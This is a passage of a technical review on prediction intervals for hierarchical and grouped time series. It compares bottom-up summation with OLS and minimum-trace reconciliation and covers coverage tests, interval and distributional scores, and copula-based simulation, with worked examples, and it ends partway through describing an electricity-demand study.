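# Prediction intervals for hierarchical time series: bottom-up summation compared with OLS and minimum-trace combination

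## Hierarchical and grouped series, coherent forecasts and prediction intervals

A hierarchical time series is a collection of time series linked by sums. For example, a country's tourist nights are the sum of its states' nights, and each state's nights are the sum of its regions' nights. *Forecast Reconciliation* (Athanasopoulos, Hyndman and colleagues, 2023) lists applications in economics, energy, tourism, retail demand and demography. Forecasters usually want their forecasts to respect these sums, and to know how far off each forecast may be. They commonly express this uncertainty with a prediction interval, a range meant to contain the future value with a stated probability.

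When each series is forecast separately, the forecasts for the detailed series seldom add up to the forecasts for their totals. The bottom-up method avoids this by forecasting only the most detailed series and summing the results. Another approach is to forecast every series at every level and then combine the forecasts with linear weights. Statisticians compared methods for single-number forecasts for decades before they turned to intervals. Comparing intervals is harder because an interval can be in the wrong place, have the wrong width, or both.

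### Series that add up

*Probabilistic Forecast Reconciliation* (Panagiotelis, Gamakumara and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the hierarchical structure with seven series. The total is the sum of two groups, A and B, where A = AA + AB and B = BA + BB. A and B could represent states, and AA, AB, BA and BB the regions within them. The four regional series form the bottom level and determine the other three.

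The summing matrix S records these sums. It has one row for each series and one column for each bottom-level series, and an entry is 1 where the column's series counts towards the row's series.

| | AA | AB | BA | BB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| AA | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AB | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| BA | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| BB | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

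If b is the vector of the four bottom-level values at some date and y the vector of all seven values, then y = Sb. The first row of S adds up all four regions, and the last four rows copy them unchanged. Only four of the entries in y can therefore vary freely, so the possible values of y form a four-dimensional subspace of seven-dimensional space, which Panagiotelis and colleagues call the coherent subspace. Seven forecasts made separately will almost never lie in it.

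Some totals can be broken down in more than one order. Shang and Smith (2013), in *Grouped time-series forecasting with an application to regional infant mortality counts*, study yearly infant deaths in Australia from 1933 to 2003, by sex and by eight states and territories. The national count can be split first by sex or first by state, and either order gives the same 16 series. Statisticians call such series grouped and, in the strict sense, use "hierarchical" only for series with one fixed order of splitting.

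Counting every level, the infant deaths make 27 series: one national, two by sex, eight by state and 16 by sex and state together. The same method still works, with a summing matrix of 27 rows and 16 columns. The column for girls' deaths in Victoria has a 1 in four rows: the national total, all girls, all Victoria, and the series itself. Data can also be both hierarchical and grouped. Shang and Hyndman (2016), in *Grouped functional time series forecasting*, use Japanese death rates for 47 prefectures, which nest inside eight regions, and split every level by sex, giving 168 series, 94 of them at the bottom level.

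### Why separate forecasts disagree

A base forecast is a forecast made for one series on its own, before any adjustment. Software often chooses and fits a model for each series automatically, commonly some form of exponential smoothing. The simplest version keeps a running level for the series, moves it part of the way towards each new observation, and uses the new level as the forecast.

Suppose region AA had a level of 40 and then recorded 50, while region AB had a level of 60 and recorded 60. State A, their sum, had a level of 100 and recorded 110. The model for AA moves its level 80% of the way to each new value, the model for AB 20%, and the model for A 50%. The forecasts are then 48 for AA, 60 for AB and 105 for A. The regional forecasts sum to 108, three more than the forecast for the state, even though the past data add up and nobody made a mistake. If all three models used the same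 fraction, the forecasts would add up too, but each model would no longer fit its own series best.

Forecasts that respect the sums are coherent. The adjustment that turns incoherent base forecasts into coherent ones is called reconciliation.

The gap matters when different people act on different levels of the hierarchy. Retailers reorder stock by product and store, plan capacity by store, and set strategy regionally or nationally (Zambon, Azzimonti and Corani, 2026, *End-to-end probabilistic hierarchical forecasting of large hierarchies via probabilistic top-down*). If their forecasts are incoherent, the stores order for one amount of demand while head office budgets for another. In *Optimal combination forecasts for hierarchical time series*, Hyndman, Ahmed and colleagues (2010) give two examples from their own work. A maker of disposable tableware wanted forecasts for all paper plates,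 each type of plate, and each type at each distribution outlet. The other example required forecasts of labour turnover for the whole economy, the major occupational groups and the individual occupations, of which the Australian classification has 340 at its finest level.

The levels also differ in how hard they are to forecast. A shop may sell none of a product for weeks and then sell three in a day. National sales of the same product are much smoother because fluctuations at individual shops partly cancel out. *Forecasting hierarchies*, a chapter of a textbook on demand forecasting, describes the low-level series as detailed but noisy. Much of the debate over bottom-up and combination methods is about whether that detail improves forecasts more than the noise harms them.

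### Prediction intervals and coherent distributions

The section *Prediction intervals* in Hyndman and Athanasopoulos's forecasting textbook gives the usual formula for normally distributed forecast errors. The interval runs from kσ below the point forecast to kσ above it, where σ is the estimated standard deviation of the forecast error at the chosen horizon. The multiplier k depends on the desired coverage probability, called the nominal level, and is 1.28 for an 80% interval and 1.96 for a 95% interval.

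Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the prediction interval, and it may differ from the nominal level. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, warns that intervals tend to be too narrow, because models often predict new data less well than their fit to past data would suggest. Very wide intervals cover nearly every outcome but are not useful, so a fair comparison must also consider width. The interval score accounts for both.

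An interval describes only one series, so we need the joint distribution of all seven to tell whether their uncertainty is consistent with the sums. A coherent distribution gives probability only to outcomes that add up. It can be pictured as a large set of simulated futures, each with a value for all seven series. Zambon and colleagues state the condition in terms of these draws, requiring every one to satisfy the sums.

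A forecaster who has a joint distribution for the bottom level can easily build a coherent distribution by repeatedly drawing the four regional values together and multiplying them by S. Panagiotelis and colleagues give an equivalent formal definition. For any set of regional values, the coherent distribution assigns the matching set of seven-series outcomes the same probability that the regional distribution assigns to the regional values.

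The forecast distribution must be joint because the spread of a sum depends on whether its parts rise and fall together. Two forecasters can agree about each of the four regions separately and still disagree about the total. Zambon and colleagues note that treating the bottom series as independent typically understates the uncertainty of the aggregates. Separate base models give seven individual distributions but no information about how the series move together. If the seven were assumed to be independent and continuous, outcomes in which the series add up correctly would have probability zero.

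### Interval endpoints need not add

The endpoints of coherent intervals generally don't add up the way the forecasts do, as a small example shows.

Suppose two regions have independent, normal forecast errors with standard deviations 3 and 4. Variances of independent errors add, so the total's error has variance 9 + 16 = 25 and standard deviation 5. The 80% intervals extend 3.8 on either side of the forecast for the first region, 5.1 for the second and 6.4 for the total. If the regions' point forecasts are 50 and 70, the total's forecast is 120 and its interval runs from 113.6 to 126.4.

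Adding the regional endpoints instead gives a half-width of 9.0 and an interval from 111.0 to 129.0. This interval contains the total about 93% of the time, rather than the nominal 80%, because it allows for both regions reaching their upper limits in the same period, which independent regions seldom do.

How wrong the added endpoints are depends on the correlation between the two errors:

| Correlation | Standard deviation of the total | Correct 80% half-width | Real coverage of ±9.0 |
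|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 3.6 | 4.6 | 99% |
| 0 | 5.0 | 6.4 | 93% |
| 0.5 | 6.1 | 7.8 | 86% |
| 1 | 7.0 | 9.0 | 80% |

Only in the last row, where the two errors move in lockstep, do the endpoints add.

Hu and Kang (2026), in *Coherence is not enough*, examine which summaries of a coherent distribution add up across the hierarchy. Means always add up, whatever the correlations between series, but quantiles may not. Interval endpoints are quantiles (an 80% interval normally runs from the 10% quantile to the 90% quantile), so they may not add up either. Medians do add up for normal distributions, where they equal the means. For continuous distributions under mild conditions, Hu and Kang show that the quantiles add up at every probability level only if the series are comonotonic, meaning that a single underlying factor moves them all up and down together.

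They also prove that reconciliation cannot remove the problem. A forecaster could reconcile the whole distribution and then take its quantiles, or take the base quantiles first and reconcile them as if they were point forecasts. If a total has at least two freely varying parts, no linear reconciliation method makes the two results agree for all normal distributions, except at the median. This applies to bottom-up summation and to the least-squares and minimum-trace combinations.

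Hu and Kang used quarterly Australian tourism figures for 76 regions, eight states and the country to make 28 one-quarter-ahead forecasts for 2011 to 2017. Under bottom-up, they compared the sum of the regions' 95% quantiles with the 95% quantile of the summed distribution. For the country, the median gap between the two was 159.9% of the width of the correct 90% interval. The lower endpoint is off by the same amount in the other direction, so an interval made from summed endpoints would be about 4.2 times as wide as the correct one. The median gap was 64% for the states and zero for the regions, because bottom-up does not change the regional forecasts. When Hu and Kang replaced the plain sum with a minimum-trace combination of all levels, the national gap was still 115%.

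Summing endpoints can also make an interval too narrow. Hu and Kang give the example of two independent events, each with a 4% chance of happening. Each event has a 96% chance of not happening, so the 95% quantile of each count is zero. But the chance that neither happens is only 92%, so the 95% quantile of the total is one. Sparse sales data are quite similar to this example.

Coherence therefore has to be checked on the distribution behind a table of intervals, because the endpoints in the table can fail to add without any error. Unless the series are comonotonic, forcing quantiles to add at every probability level makes at least one of them wrong for its own series.

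### What a forecaster can do with the base forecasts

The first option is to leave the forecasts unadjusted, so each series keeps the interval from its own model and the set stays incoherent. This is the natural benchmark, since a method that makes forecasts add up would not be worth using if it made them much less accurate.

Bottom-up summation uses only the base forecasts of the most detailed series. It leaves the bottom-level prediction intervals unchanged and derives the aggregate intervals from the distribution of the sums. *Single level approaches*, another section of Hyndman and Athanasopoulos's OTexts textbook, explains that this method loses no information through aggregation, but that bottom-level data can be noisy and hard to model.

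Combination uses a weight matrix G to turn the base forecasts of all series into new bottom-level forecasts, which the summing matrix S then adds up. Ordinary least squares (OLS) chooses G from the structure of the sums alone, whereas minimum trace (MinT) also uses the variances and covariances of the forecast errors. With combination, a good national forecast can correct poor regional ones, so the regional intervals change too.

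### From bottom-up studies to the first intervals

The methods in the early literature all forecast a single level of the hierarchy. Researchers mainly disagreed over whether to work bottom-up or top-down, which means forecasting the total and dividing it according to historical shares. Hyndman and colleagues trace the argument back to Grunfeld and Griliches, who held in 1960 that detailed data contain so many errors that forecasting the aggregate directly may be more accurate. Orcutt and co-authors in 1968, and Edwards and Orcutt in 1969, replied that aggregation discards substantial information.

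Empirical studies in the 1970s mostly found that detailed data gave better forecasts. Kinney found in 1971 that company earnings broken down by market segment gave better forecasts than firm-level figures. In 1976 Collins found the same for the sales and profits of 96 firms, and Dunn and co-authors for telephone demand. Later work added conditions. Schwarzkopf and co-authors, for instance, concluded in 1988 that bottom-up forecasting was better except where the lowest-level data were missing or unreliable.

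In a paper circulated in 2010 and published in 2011, Hyndman and colleagues proposed treating the base forecasts of all levels as noisy measurements of the same unknown bottom-level means and estimating those means by regression. If the base forecast errors add up across the hierarchy as the series do, at least approximately, ordinary least squares gives the best linear unbiased estimates without an estimate of the error covariances. They also proved that top-down forecasts are biased even when the base forecasts are not.

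The paper gives a formula for the variance of any linearly reconciled forecast, but using it to construct prediction intervals requires the covariances that the OLS shortcut avoided. The paper leaves estimating them to later work.

Three years after that manuscript, Shang and Smith still found little or no work on prediction intervals for grouped series. Their bottom-up method simulated many futures from the exponential smoothing model of each bottom-level series, summed them, and took the quantiles of the sums. Shang and Hyndman then compared the intervals from independent forecasts, bottom-up and optimal combination on the Japanese death rates. Bottom-up gave the most accurate intervals overall. Panagiotelis and colleagues describe Shang and Hyndman's work, published in 2017, as an early attempt that reconciled quantiles instead of point forecasts. Hu and Kang's result implies that reconciled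 quantiles are generally not the quantiles of any reconciled distribution.

*Coherent Probabilistic Forecasts for Hierarchical Time Series* (Ben Taieb, Taylor and Hyndman, 2017) criticised earlier research for focusing on means and proposed an algorithm that produces coherent forecasts of the whole distribution. According to *Reconciliation of probabilistic forecasts* (2018), this algorithm still relied on the bottom-up approach for everything except the mean and variance. The 2018 paper's method uses the full predictive distributions from every level.

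## How prediction intervals are scored

Point error, the distance between a single-number forecast and the outcome, doesn't depend on an interval's width, so a method can have lower point error but worse intervals. Suppose method P's forecasts of a national total have normal errors with a standard deviation of 9, and method Q's errors have a standard deviation of 10. P has the lower mean squared error, 81 compared with 100. But if P's standard deviation is wrongly estimated as 4.5, its 80% intervals extend 5.8 either side of the forecast and contain only 48% of outcomes. If Q's is correctly estimated as 10, its intervals extend 12.8 either side and contain 80%.

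Linear combination can easily produce an interval with a good centre but the wrong width. The weights determine the centre, but the width also depends on an estimate of the error covariances, and that estimate can be poor even when the weights are good.

The choice of point error measure also matters. *Commentary on evaluating hierarchical forecasts* explains that a different one-number summary of the forecast distribution minimises the expected value of each measure. For example, the forecast with the smallest expected absolute error is also the one with the smallest expected squared error only if the distribution is symmetric.

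### Coverage and Christoffersen's test

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside their prediction intervals. Each outcome inside its interval counts as a hit, and each one outside counts as a miss. An interval with nominal level 1 − α should miss with probability α, which is 0.2 for an 80% interval. Coverage over a finite number of forecasts will differ from the nominal level by chance, so the forecaster needs to test whether the difference is too large to be due to chance.

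Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating interval forecasts*, objected that most earlier work tested only overall coverage and assumed errors of constant variance even where this was clearly false. An 80% interval of fixed width might cover 95% of outcomes in each of three quiet quarters and 35% in the holiday quarter. Its overall coverage would be exactly 80%, but its coverage would be too high in the quiet quarters and too low in the holiday quarter. Christoffersen therefore required misses to occur at the right rate and independently of one another.

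Lopez (1998), in *Methods for Evaluating Value-at-Risk Estimates*, sets out the test as the sum of two likelihood-ratio statistics. For x misses in n forecasts, with observed miss rate p = x/n, the statistic for overall coverage is

LR(coverage) = 2 [x log(p/α) + (n − x) log((1 − p)/(1 − α))].

The coverage test statistic is zero when the miss rate is exactly α and grows as the miss rate moves away from α. If the intervals are correct, the statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, so a value above 3.84 leads to rejection at the 5% level.

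The statistic for independence uses pairs of consecutive periods. Let n00 be the number of hits followed by a hit, n01 hits followed by a miss, n10 misses followed by a hit, and n11 misses followed by a miss. The miss rate after a hit is π0 = n01/(n00 + n01), the miss rate after a miss is π1 = n11/(n10 + n11), and π is the miss rate over all pairs. Then

LR(independence) = 2 [n00 log(1 − π0) + n01 log π0 + n10 log(1 − π1) + n11 log π1 − (n00 + n10) log(1 − π) − (n01 + n11) log π].

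This statistic also has one degree of freedom and a 5% critical value of 3.84. The sum of the two statistics has two degrees of freedom and a 5% critical value of 5.99.

Suppose an 80% interval misses in 20 of 100 periods, and the misses come in ten separate pairs of consecutive periods. Overall coverage is exactly 80%, so the first statistic is zero. But the miss rate is 50% after a miss and 13% after a hit, which gives an independence statistic of 11.9, and the joint test rejects the intervals.

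As *Data-Driven Risk Measurement by SV-GARCH-EVT Model* (2022) points out, the test measures dependence only between consecutive periods, so it can miss a seasonal pattern in quarterly data. Forecasts several steps ahead need a different version of the test, because their errors overlap and correct intervals may miss several times in a row.

The test also needs a lot of data. With 100 forecasts, the coverage statistic does not reject an 80% interval if its observed coverage is between 72% and 87%. With 28 forecasts, the number in Hu and Kang's tourism comparison, the range is 64% to 93%. Lopez simulated portfolio returns whose variance changed from day to day and tested forecasts of the lowest 1% of returns. A model that held the variance constant at its true average was wrong almost every day, but the joint test rejected it in only 25.4% of the simulations.

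### Why coverage needs a measure of width

Higher coverage does not always mean better intervals. Doubling the width of method Q's intervals would raise their coverage from 80% to 99% without adding any information about the series.

Intervals can have coverage close to the nominal level and still be useless. A forecaster could ignore the data and, at random, issue an interval from minus infinity to infinity 80% of the time and an empty interval the rest of the time. The hits would be independent and occur 80% of the time, so the intervals would satisfy both of Christoffersen's conditions.

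*On the Comparison of Interval Forecasts* (Askanazi, Diebold and colleagues, 2018) discusses the usual remedy of keeping only the methods with correct coverage and choosing the one with the shortest intervals. This works if coverage is correct. In practice, most methods miss the nominal level by some amount, and the rule cannot rank two methods that both cover too little. If the rule treats the nominal level as a minimum, it also doesn't penalize excess coverage. A usable measure has to balance interval width against misses.

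### The interval score

The interval score, which Askanazi and colleagues trace to Winkler's work of 1972, makes this trade in one number. For an interval from l to u and an outcome y, it is

(u − l) + (2/α)(l − y) if y is below l, or
(u − l) + (2/α)(y − u) if y is above u,

and simply u − l if y falls inside. The first term is the width, which the forecaster pays every time. The second is a penalty proportional to the distance by which the interval missed. Lower scores are better.

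At the 80% level, α is 0.2 and the penalty is 10 points for each unit by which the outcome falls outside the interval. If the outcome is 113, an interval from 90 to 110 scores 20 + 10 × 3 = 50, while an interval from 80 to 120 contains the outcome and scores 40. If the outcome is 105, both intervals contain it and the narrower one has the lower, better score, 20 compared with 40. The two scores are equal if the outcome is 112.

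The factor 2/α gives the forecaster a reason to report the right endpoints. Raising the upper endpoint u by one unit adds 1 to the width and reduces the penalty by 2/α whenever the outcome lies above the new endpoint. These two changes cancel in expectation when the probability of an outcome above u is α/2, which is 10% for an 80% interval. The same reasoning applies to the lower endpoint. A score is proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the true one, and the interval score is proper for intervals that leave equal probability on each side.

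For normal errors the expected score has a simple form. With the usual multiplier k and the true standard deviation σ, the width is 2kσ. The average distance by which outcomes exceed the upper endpoint, counting zero when they don't, is σ(φ(k) − kα/2), where φ is the standard normal density. There are two endpoints and each carries the factor 2/α, so the expected penalty is

(4/α)σφ(k) − 2kσ.

Adding the width cancels the last term and leaves an expected score of (4/α)φ(k)σ, which is about 3.5σ for an 80% interval and 4.7σ for a 95% interval. Among correctly specified normal intervals, the method with the smaller error standard deviation therefore has the better expected score, and a 10% smaller standard deviation lowers that score by 10%.

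The ranking can change when a method's intervals are based on an inaccurate estimate of its errors. The table gives the expected scores of 80% intervals from methods P and Q and from two variants.

| Method | True standard deviation | Standard deviation used | Coverage | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 9 | 4.5 | 48% | 39.9 |
| P with correct width | 9 | 9 | 80% | 31.6 |
| Q | 10 | 10 | 80% | 35.1 |
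| Q with doubled width | 10 | 20 | 99% | 51.6 |

P has better point forecasts than Q but scores worse because its intervals are too narrow. With the correct width, P would score better than Q. Doubling the width of Q's intervals worsens the score more than halving the width of P's, even though the doubled intervals almost always contain the actual value.

A single bad period can decide a comparison based on the interval score. At the 95% level, the penalty for a miss is 40 times the distance between the observation and the interval, and 28 forecasts should produce only one or two misses. Askanazi and colleagues also object that the score suits only intervals built from stated quantiles. The shortest 80% interval for a skewed series, such as sparse sales, does not leave 10% on each side, so the score puts it at a disadvantage. They conclude that forecasters should publish whole distributions,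 which can be evaluated with proper scores.

### Scores for whole distributions

*Probabilistic forecast reconciliation under the Gaussian framework* (Wickramasuriya, 2021) uses the interval score and four scores that evaluate a whole distribution. For all five, a lower score means a better forecast.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) evaluates the forecast distribution of a single series. It is the average distance between a draw from that distribution and the outcome, minus half the average distance between two independent draws. For a correct normal forecast, its expected value is about 0.56σ, so it ranks such forecasts in the same order as the interval score.

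The energy score extends the CRPS to the joint forecast of all the series. It replaces each distance between numbers with the straight-line distance between vectors that hold one value for each series. Wickramasuriya cites two studies that found the score can be poor at detecting wrong correlations.

The variogram score also evaluates the joint forecast and is designed to be more sensitive to correlations. For each pair of series, it takes the absolute difference between the two outcomes, usually square-rooted, and compares it with the expected value under the forecast distribution. Because it uses only differences, it cannot detect an error that shifts every series by the same amount.

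The log score is minus the logarithm of the forecast density at the outcome. It can evaluate the forecast for one series or the joint forecast, depending on which density the forecaster supplies. It heavily penalizes forecasts that assigned very low density to the outcome, so a few outliers can have a large effect.

A method that gets the correlations between series wrong can have a poor joint score even if its intervals are good for every series. A method can also have a good joint score despite poor intervals for a few small series. The interval score is the most direct evidence for comparing prediction intervals, and the joint scores show whether the distribution behind the intervals is sound.

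### When the log score is improper

Panagiotelis and colleagues proved that the joint log score is improper for comparing incoherent forecasts with coherent ones. When lower-level series always sum to their totals, some incoherent forecasts score better than the true distribution.

The proof constructs an incoherent forecast that gets a better log score than the true distribution. In the hierarchy of seven series, each outcome can be described by the four regional values and three gaps, which measure how far the total and the two states are from the sums of their regions. The gaps are always zero in real data. The incoherent forecast uses the true distribution of the regions but lets each gap vary independently and normally around zero, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The density of each gap at zero is then about 40, which has a natural logarithm of 3.7, so the three gaps together improve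 the score by about 11 points, whatever the outcome. This advantage grows without limit as the standard deviation approaches zero.

An incoherent forecast spreads its probability over seven dimensions and a coherent one over four, so their densities can't be compared directly. For example, changing the unit from nights to thousands of nights moves the log-score difference by about 21 points in favour of the incoherent forecast.

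Because of the theorem, the joint log score cannot show whether reconciliation improved on the base forecasts, so Wickramasuriya leaves the base forecasts out of the joint log-score comparisons. The energy score remains proper for this comparison, as does the log score of a single series, where coherence imposes no constraint.

Comparisons between coherent methods, such as bottom-up and minimum trace, are also unaffected. For these, Panagiotelis and colleagues show that the log score of the full hierarchy differs from that of the bottom level by a constant, so the bottom level alone gives the same ranking. Wickramasuriya makes such a comparison in proving that minimum-trace weights minimise the expected log score for normal forecasts. Under the energy score, however, the ranking can change if the forecaster leaves out the upper levels.

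### Averaging across levels

A hierarchy produces one interval score for each series, and most studies average them. Athanasopoulos and Kourentzes (2022), in *On the Evaluation of Hierarchical Forecasts*, include the scale and units of the series among the difficulties this raises. Here are invented mean interval scores for two methods on the seven-series hierarchy:

| Level | Number of series | Method X | Method Y | Change from X to Y |
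|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 1 | 240 | 190 | −21% |
| States | 2 | 150 each | 150 each | 0% |
| Regions | 4 | 100 each | 110 each | +10% |

The plain average over the seven series is 134.3 for X and 132.9 for Y, so Y scores better. Averaging the percentage changes from X to Y over the seven series gives +2.7%, so X scores better, because four of the series are regions. Averaging the changes over the three levels gives −3.6%, which favours Y again. All three calculations are correct, but they weight the total differently.

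Squared errors give large series even more weight than interval scores do. Suppose a country has 77 regions of equal size with independent errors. The standard deviation of the national error is √77, or about 8.8, times that of a region. The national series therefore counts as much as about nine regions in a plain average of interval scores, and as much as all 77 in an average of squared errors. A method that is good at the top level and poor at the bottom can have a lower average squared error than another method but a worse average interval score, even if all its intervals have the correct width.

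The same effect appears in real data. With one family of base models for Australian tourism, Wickramasuriya found that OLS reduced mean squared error relative to bottom-up by 24.1% on average, compared with 18.8% for a minimum-trace combination. For the 77 regions alone, minimum trace gave the larger reduction, 4.0% compared with 2.7% for OLS. The energy score is similarly weighted towards the aggregates, because their large errors dominate the straight-line distance.

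Dividing each score by a typical error for its series removes the units, but the average across all series then depends mostly on the bottom level, which has the most series. Reporting results separately for each level avoids having to choose weights for the levels, and it lets a retailer who orders stock by shop ignore a gain that occurs only in the national forecast. But the top-level result comes from a single series, so a small difference there is weak evidence unless it is measured over many forecast dates.

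## Bottom-up: summing the distributions of the most detailed series

Bottom-up intervals for the totals usually come from simulating futures of the bottom-level series and adding them up with the summing matrix S. If the errors are normal, simulation is unnecessary. Corani, Azzimonti and colleagues (2019) give the formula in *Probabilistic Reconciliation of Hierarchical Forecast via Bayes' Rule*: if the bottom-level forecasts have mean b and error covariance Σ, the forecast for the whole hierarchy has mean Sb and covariance SΣS′. The variance of a total is therefore the sum of all the variances and covariances of its parts.

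### The case for bottom-up

Bottom-up forecasts are coherent by construction, and the method needs no weights. For the seven-series hierarchy, bottom-up intervals require only the ten variances and covariances of the four regions' forecast errors, whereas a minimum-trace combination requires 28 because it uses the errors of all seven base forecasts. Poor estimates of those ten make the bottom-up intervals too wide or too narrow but don't shift their centres.

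Each bottom-level series can also have a forecast distribution of any shape that suits it. For example, sales of a slow-moving product are whole numbers and often zero, and their sums are also whole and never negative. Zambon and colleagues point out that reconciling simulated values with a linear formula suits only continuous data and can produce negative sales.

Aggregation can hide patterns that are obvious in the detailed data. Suppose a state has two regions, AA and AB. Over four successive years, sales were 10, 20, 40 and 80 in AA, and 80, 40, 20 and 10 in AB. If the doubling and halving continue, next year's sales will be 160 and 5, a total of 165. The state totals for the four years were 90, 60, 60 and 90, which give no reason to expect such a jump.

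The most general argument for the bottom-up approach is a theorem by Bertani, Jensen and Satopää (2025), in *Joint Bottom-Up Method for Probabilistic Forecasting of Hierarchical Time Series*. They prove that the true joint distribution of the bottom level, given its past, is enough to minimise the expected value of any strictly proper score for the whole hierarchy. A score is strictly proper if only the true distribution minimises its expected value. The theorem holds because the probabilities of all combinations of regional values determine the probability of every value of the total. The total's history adds no information, since it is the sum of the regional histories. A separate forecast of the total therefore cannot improve a joint regional forecast that is already correct.

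### The case against

Forecasters do not have the correct joint forecast and must estimate one, which is often hardest at the noisy bottom level. Corani and colleagues argue that the smoother upper-level series give better estimates of seasonal patterns and the effects of outside variables, and that bottom-up ignores those series.

A single product's sales history may contain little for a forecasting model to learn. According to Zambon and colleagues, Spiliotis and co-authors found in 2021 that fixed distributions fitted to past sales matched or beat statistical and machine-learning models on the roughly 30,000 bottom-level series of Walmart sales in the M5 forecasting competition. Fixed distributions do not account for trends, which matter most at the upper levels.

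A bias too small to notice in one series can also become serious in a sum. If the forecasts for 1,578 households are each too high by a twentieth of the household's error standard deviation, the total is too high by 79 household standard deviations. If the errors are otherwise independent, the standard deviation of their sum is only 40 times that of one household. The total's interval is therefore about two of its own standard deviations too high, and a nominal 80% interval covers 24% of outcomes.

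A good forecast of the total could reveal this bias, but the bottom-up method doesn't use one. Bertani and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule out a gain from using such a forecast, because base models usually use only the past of their own series. Upper-level forecasts can help whenever their difference from the summed forecasts is correlated with the bottom-level errors.

Zambon and colleagues' own method directly forecasts only about 0.3% of the series, all of them aggregates, and divides the simulated totals among the products using distributions of past proportions. It had a lower average quantile error across levels than the competing methods on both the M5 data and a retail data set of about 300,000 series. Its last step is still a bottom-up sum of joint product-level samples. Bottom-up has had successes on less erratic data, such as the Japanese death rates studied by Shang and Hyndman.

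### How correlation affects the total's interval

Even if every bottom-level interval is correct, the interval for the total can be badly wrong. For example, 16 series might have forecast errors that each have a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.3 between every pair. The variance of the summed errors is the total of 16 variances of 1 and 16 × 15 = 240 covariances of 0.3, which is 16 + 72 = 88, so the standard deviation is 9.4.

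A forecaster who draws the 16 series independently omits the 72 that the covariances add to the variance of the total, and gets a standard deviation of 4. The nominal 80% interval for the total then extends 5.1 on either side of the forecast instead of 12.0, and it covers only about 41% of outcomes. Its expected interval score is 44.7, compared with 32.9 for the correct interval. The point forecast and the 16 bottom-level intervals are the same in both cases, so checking them would not reveal the mistake.

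The problem gets worse as the data become more detailed. For n equally variable series with correlation ρ between every pair, the true standard deviation of the total is √(1 + (n − 1)ρ) times the value under independence. The table shows the actual coverage of a nominal 80% interval for the total when the forecaster assumes independence.

| Number of bottom-level series | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.3 |
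|---|---|---|
| 4 | 74% | 65% |
| 16 | 58% | 41% |
| 100 | 30% | 18% |
| 308 | 18% | 11% |

A correlation of 0.1 is hard to see in a plot of two series, but with 308 series it is enough to make the interval for the total badly wrong. Bertani and colleagues report average absolute correlations of about 0.10 among 308 Australian tourism series and 0.36 among 149 Walmart products. These averages are only a rough guide to the table, because absolute values hide which correlations are negative, and correlations between series can differ from those between their forecast errors.

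Negative correlation has the opposite effect. If customers switch between 16 brands and the errors have a pairwise correlation of −0.05, the standard deviation of the total is 2. The interval that assumes independence is then twice as wide as it should be and covers 99% of outcomes.

### Drawing residuals from the same dates

One way to supply the dependence is to simulate the future with errors that occurred together in the past.

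1. Fit a model to each bottom-level series. Put its residuals, the one-step-ahead errors on past data, in a table with one row per date and one column per series.
2. Pick a date at random and take the whole row.
3. Add each residual to the forecast for its own series, and update each model as if the resulting value had been observed. For forecasts several steps ahead, continue with the rows that follow, so that any dependence between neighbouring dates remains.
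4. Multiply the simulated values by S. Repeat the procedure thousands of times and take the quantiles for each series.

If a heatwave raised electricity demand everywhere on one date, most residuals for that date are positive, and a simulation that uses them together also gives a high total. Picking a separate date for each series would lose the correlation between them. Wickramasuriya criticises Shang's 2017 method for this, because it resampled each infant mortality series independently. Gamakumara's 2020 version draws blocks of residuals jointly, simulates all levels and then reconciles them. A bottom-up forecaster needs only the residuals of the bottom-level series.

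This procedure doesn't assume normal errors or require a covariance matrix, but it can only reuse combinations of errors that are in the record. With 100 dates, the lower endpoint of a 95% interval one step ahead depends on the two or three dates when that series fell furthest below its forecast. Chatfield's warning about overly narrow intervals also applies, even if the procedure captures the dependence between series correctly.

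### Reordering samples to match past ranks

A forecaster who already has a good distribution for each series can use a copula to add only the dependence between them. A copula is a function that describes how variables move together, separately from their individual distributions. Sklar proved in 1959 that any continuous joint distribution consists of its individual distributions and one unique copula.

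An empirical copula takes the dependence between series from the ranks of their past outcomes. Suppose a forecaster has drawn four values of tomorrow's consumption for each of two households: 9, 1, 4 and 2 for the first, and 0, 5, 3 and 6 for the second. Adding them in the order drawn gives totals of 9, 6, 7 and 8. The forecaster then ranks each household's own outcomes in four past periods, with 1 for the lowest, and rearranges that household's draws to match.

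| Past period | Rank, first household | Rank, second household | First sample | Second sample | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 9 |

Each household still has the same four values, so its own interval doesn't change. But the totals now range from 2 to 15 instead of from 6 to 9, because the two households tended to have high consumption at the same time.

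Ben Taieb, Taylor and Hyndman (2020), in *Hierarchical Probabilistic Forecasting of Electricity Demand with Smart Meter Data*, built a forecasting algorithm on this idea. A single copula for 1,578 households would be very hard to estimate, so they used a separate small copula for each total, covering only the series directly below it.

1. Fit a base model to every series, including the totals. For each past period, record where the outcome fell in its forecast distribution, and rank these positions over time.
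2. Use the base forecast errors to compute minimum-trace weights, and use the weights to revise the mean forecasts.
3. Draw samples independently from each household's forecast distribution, and shift them so that their mean equals the revised mean.
4. For each group of households, rearrange the samples to match the past ranks and add them up.
5. Treat the sums as the samples for the next level, rearrange them in the same way, and continue to the top.

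The method is a hybrid because step 3 shifts the means to their minimum-trace (MinT) values. Only the spread and shape of the distributions come from the bottom level. The upper levels also influence the dependence, since the ranks in step 5 come from base models of the group totals. The shift does not change the width of each household's interval, although a more accurate mean would justify a narrower one.

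### Electricity demand in 1,578 homes

Ben Taieb and colleagues tested the algorithm on half-hourly electricity use in British homes from April 2009 to July 2010. The hierarchy has 1,578 meters at the bottom, three levels of geographical totals with 40, 11 and 3 series, and one regional total at the top. They fitted the models to about 12 months of data and evaluated them on the last 92 days. At 23:30 each day, they forecast all 48 half-hours of the next day.

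The forecast for a single home was a smoothed distribution of its past consumption at the same half-hour on the same type of day, with more weight on recent weeks. The 55 totals had an exponential smoothing model with daily and weekly cycles. The comparison covered seven methods:

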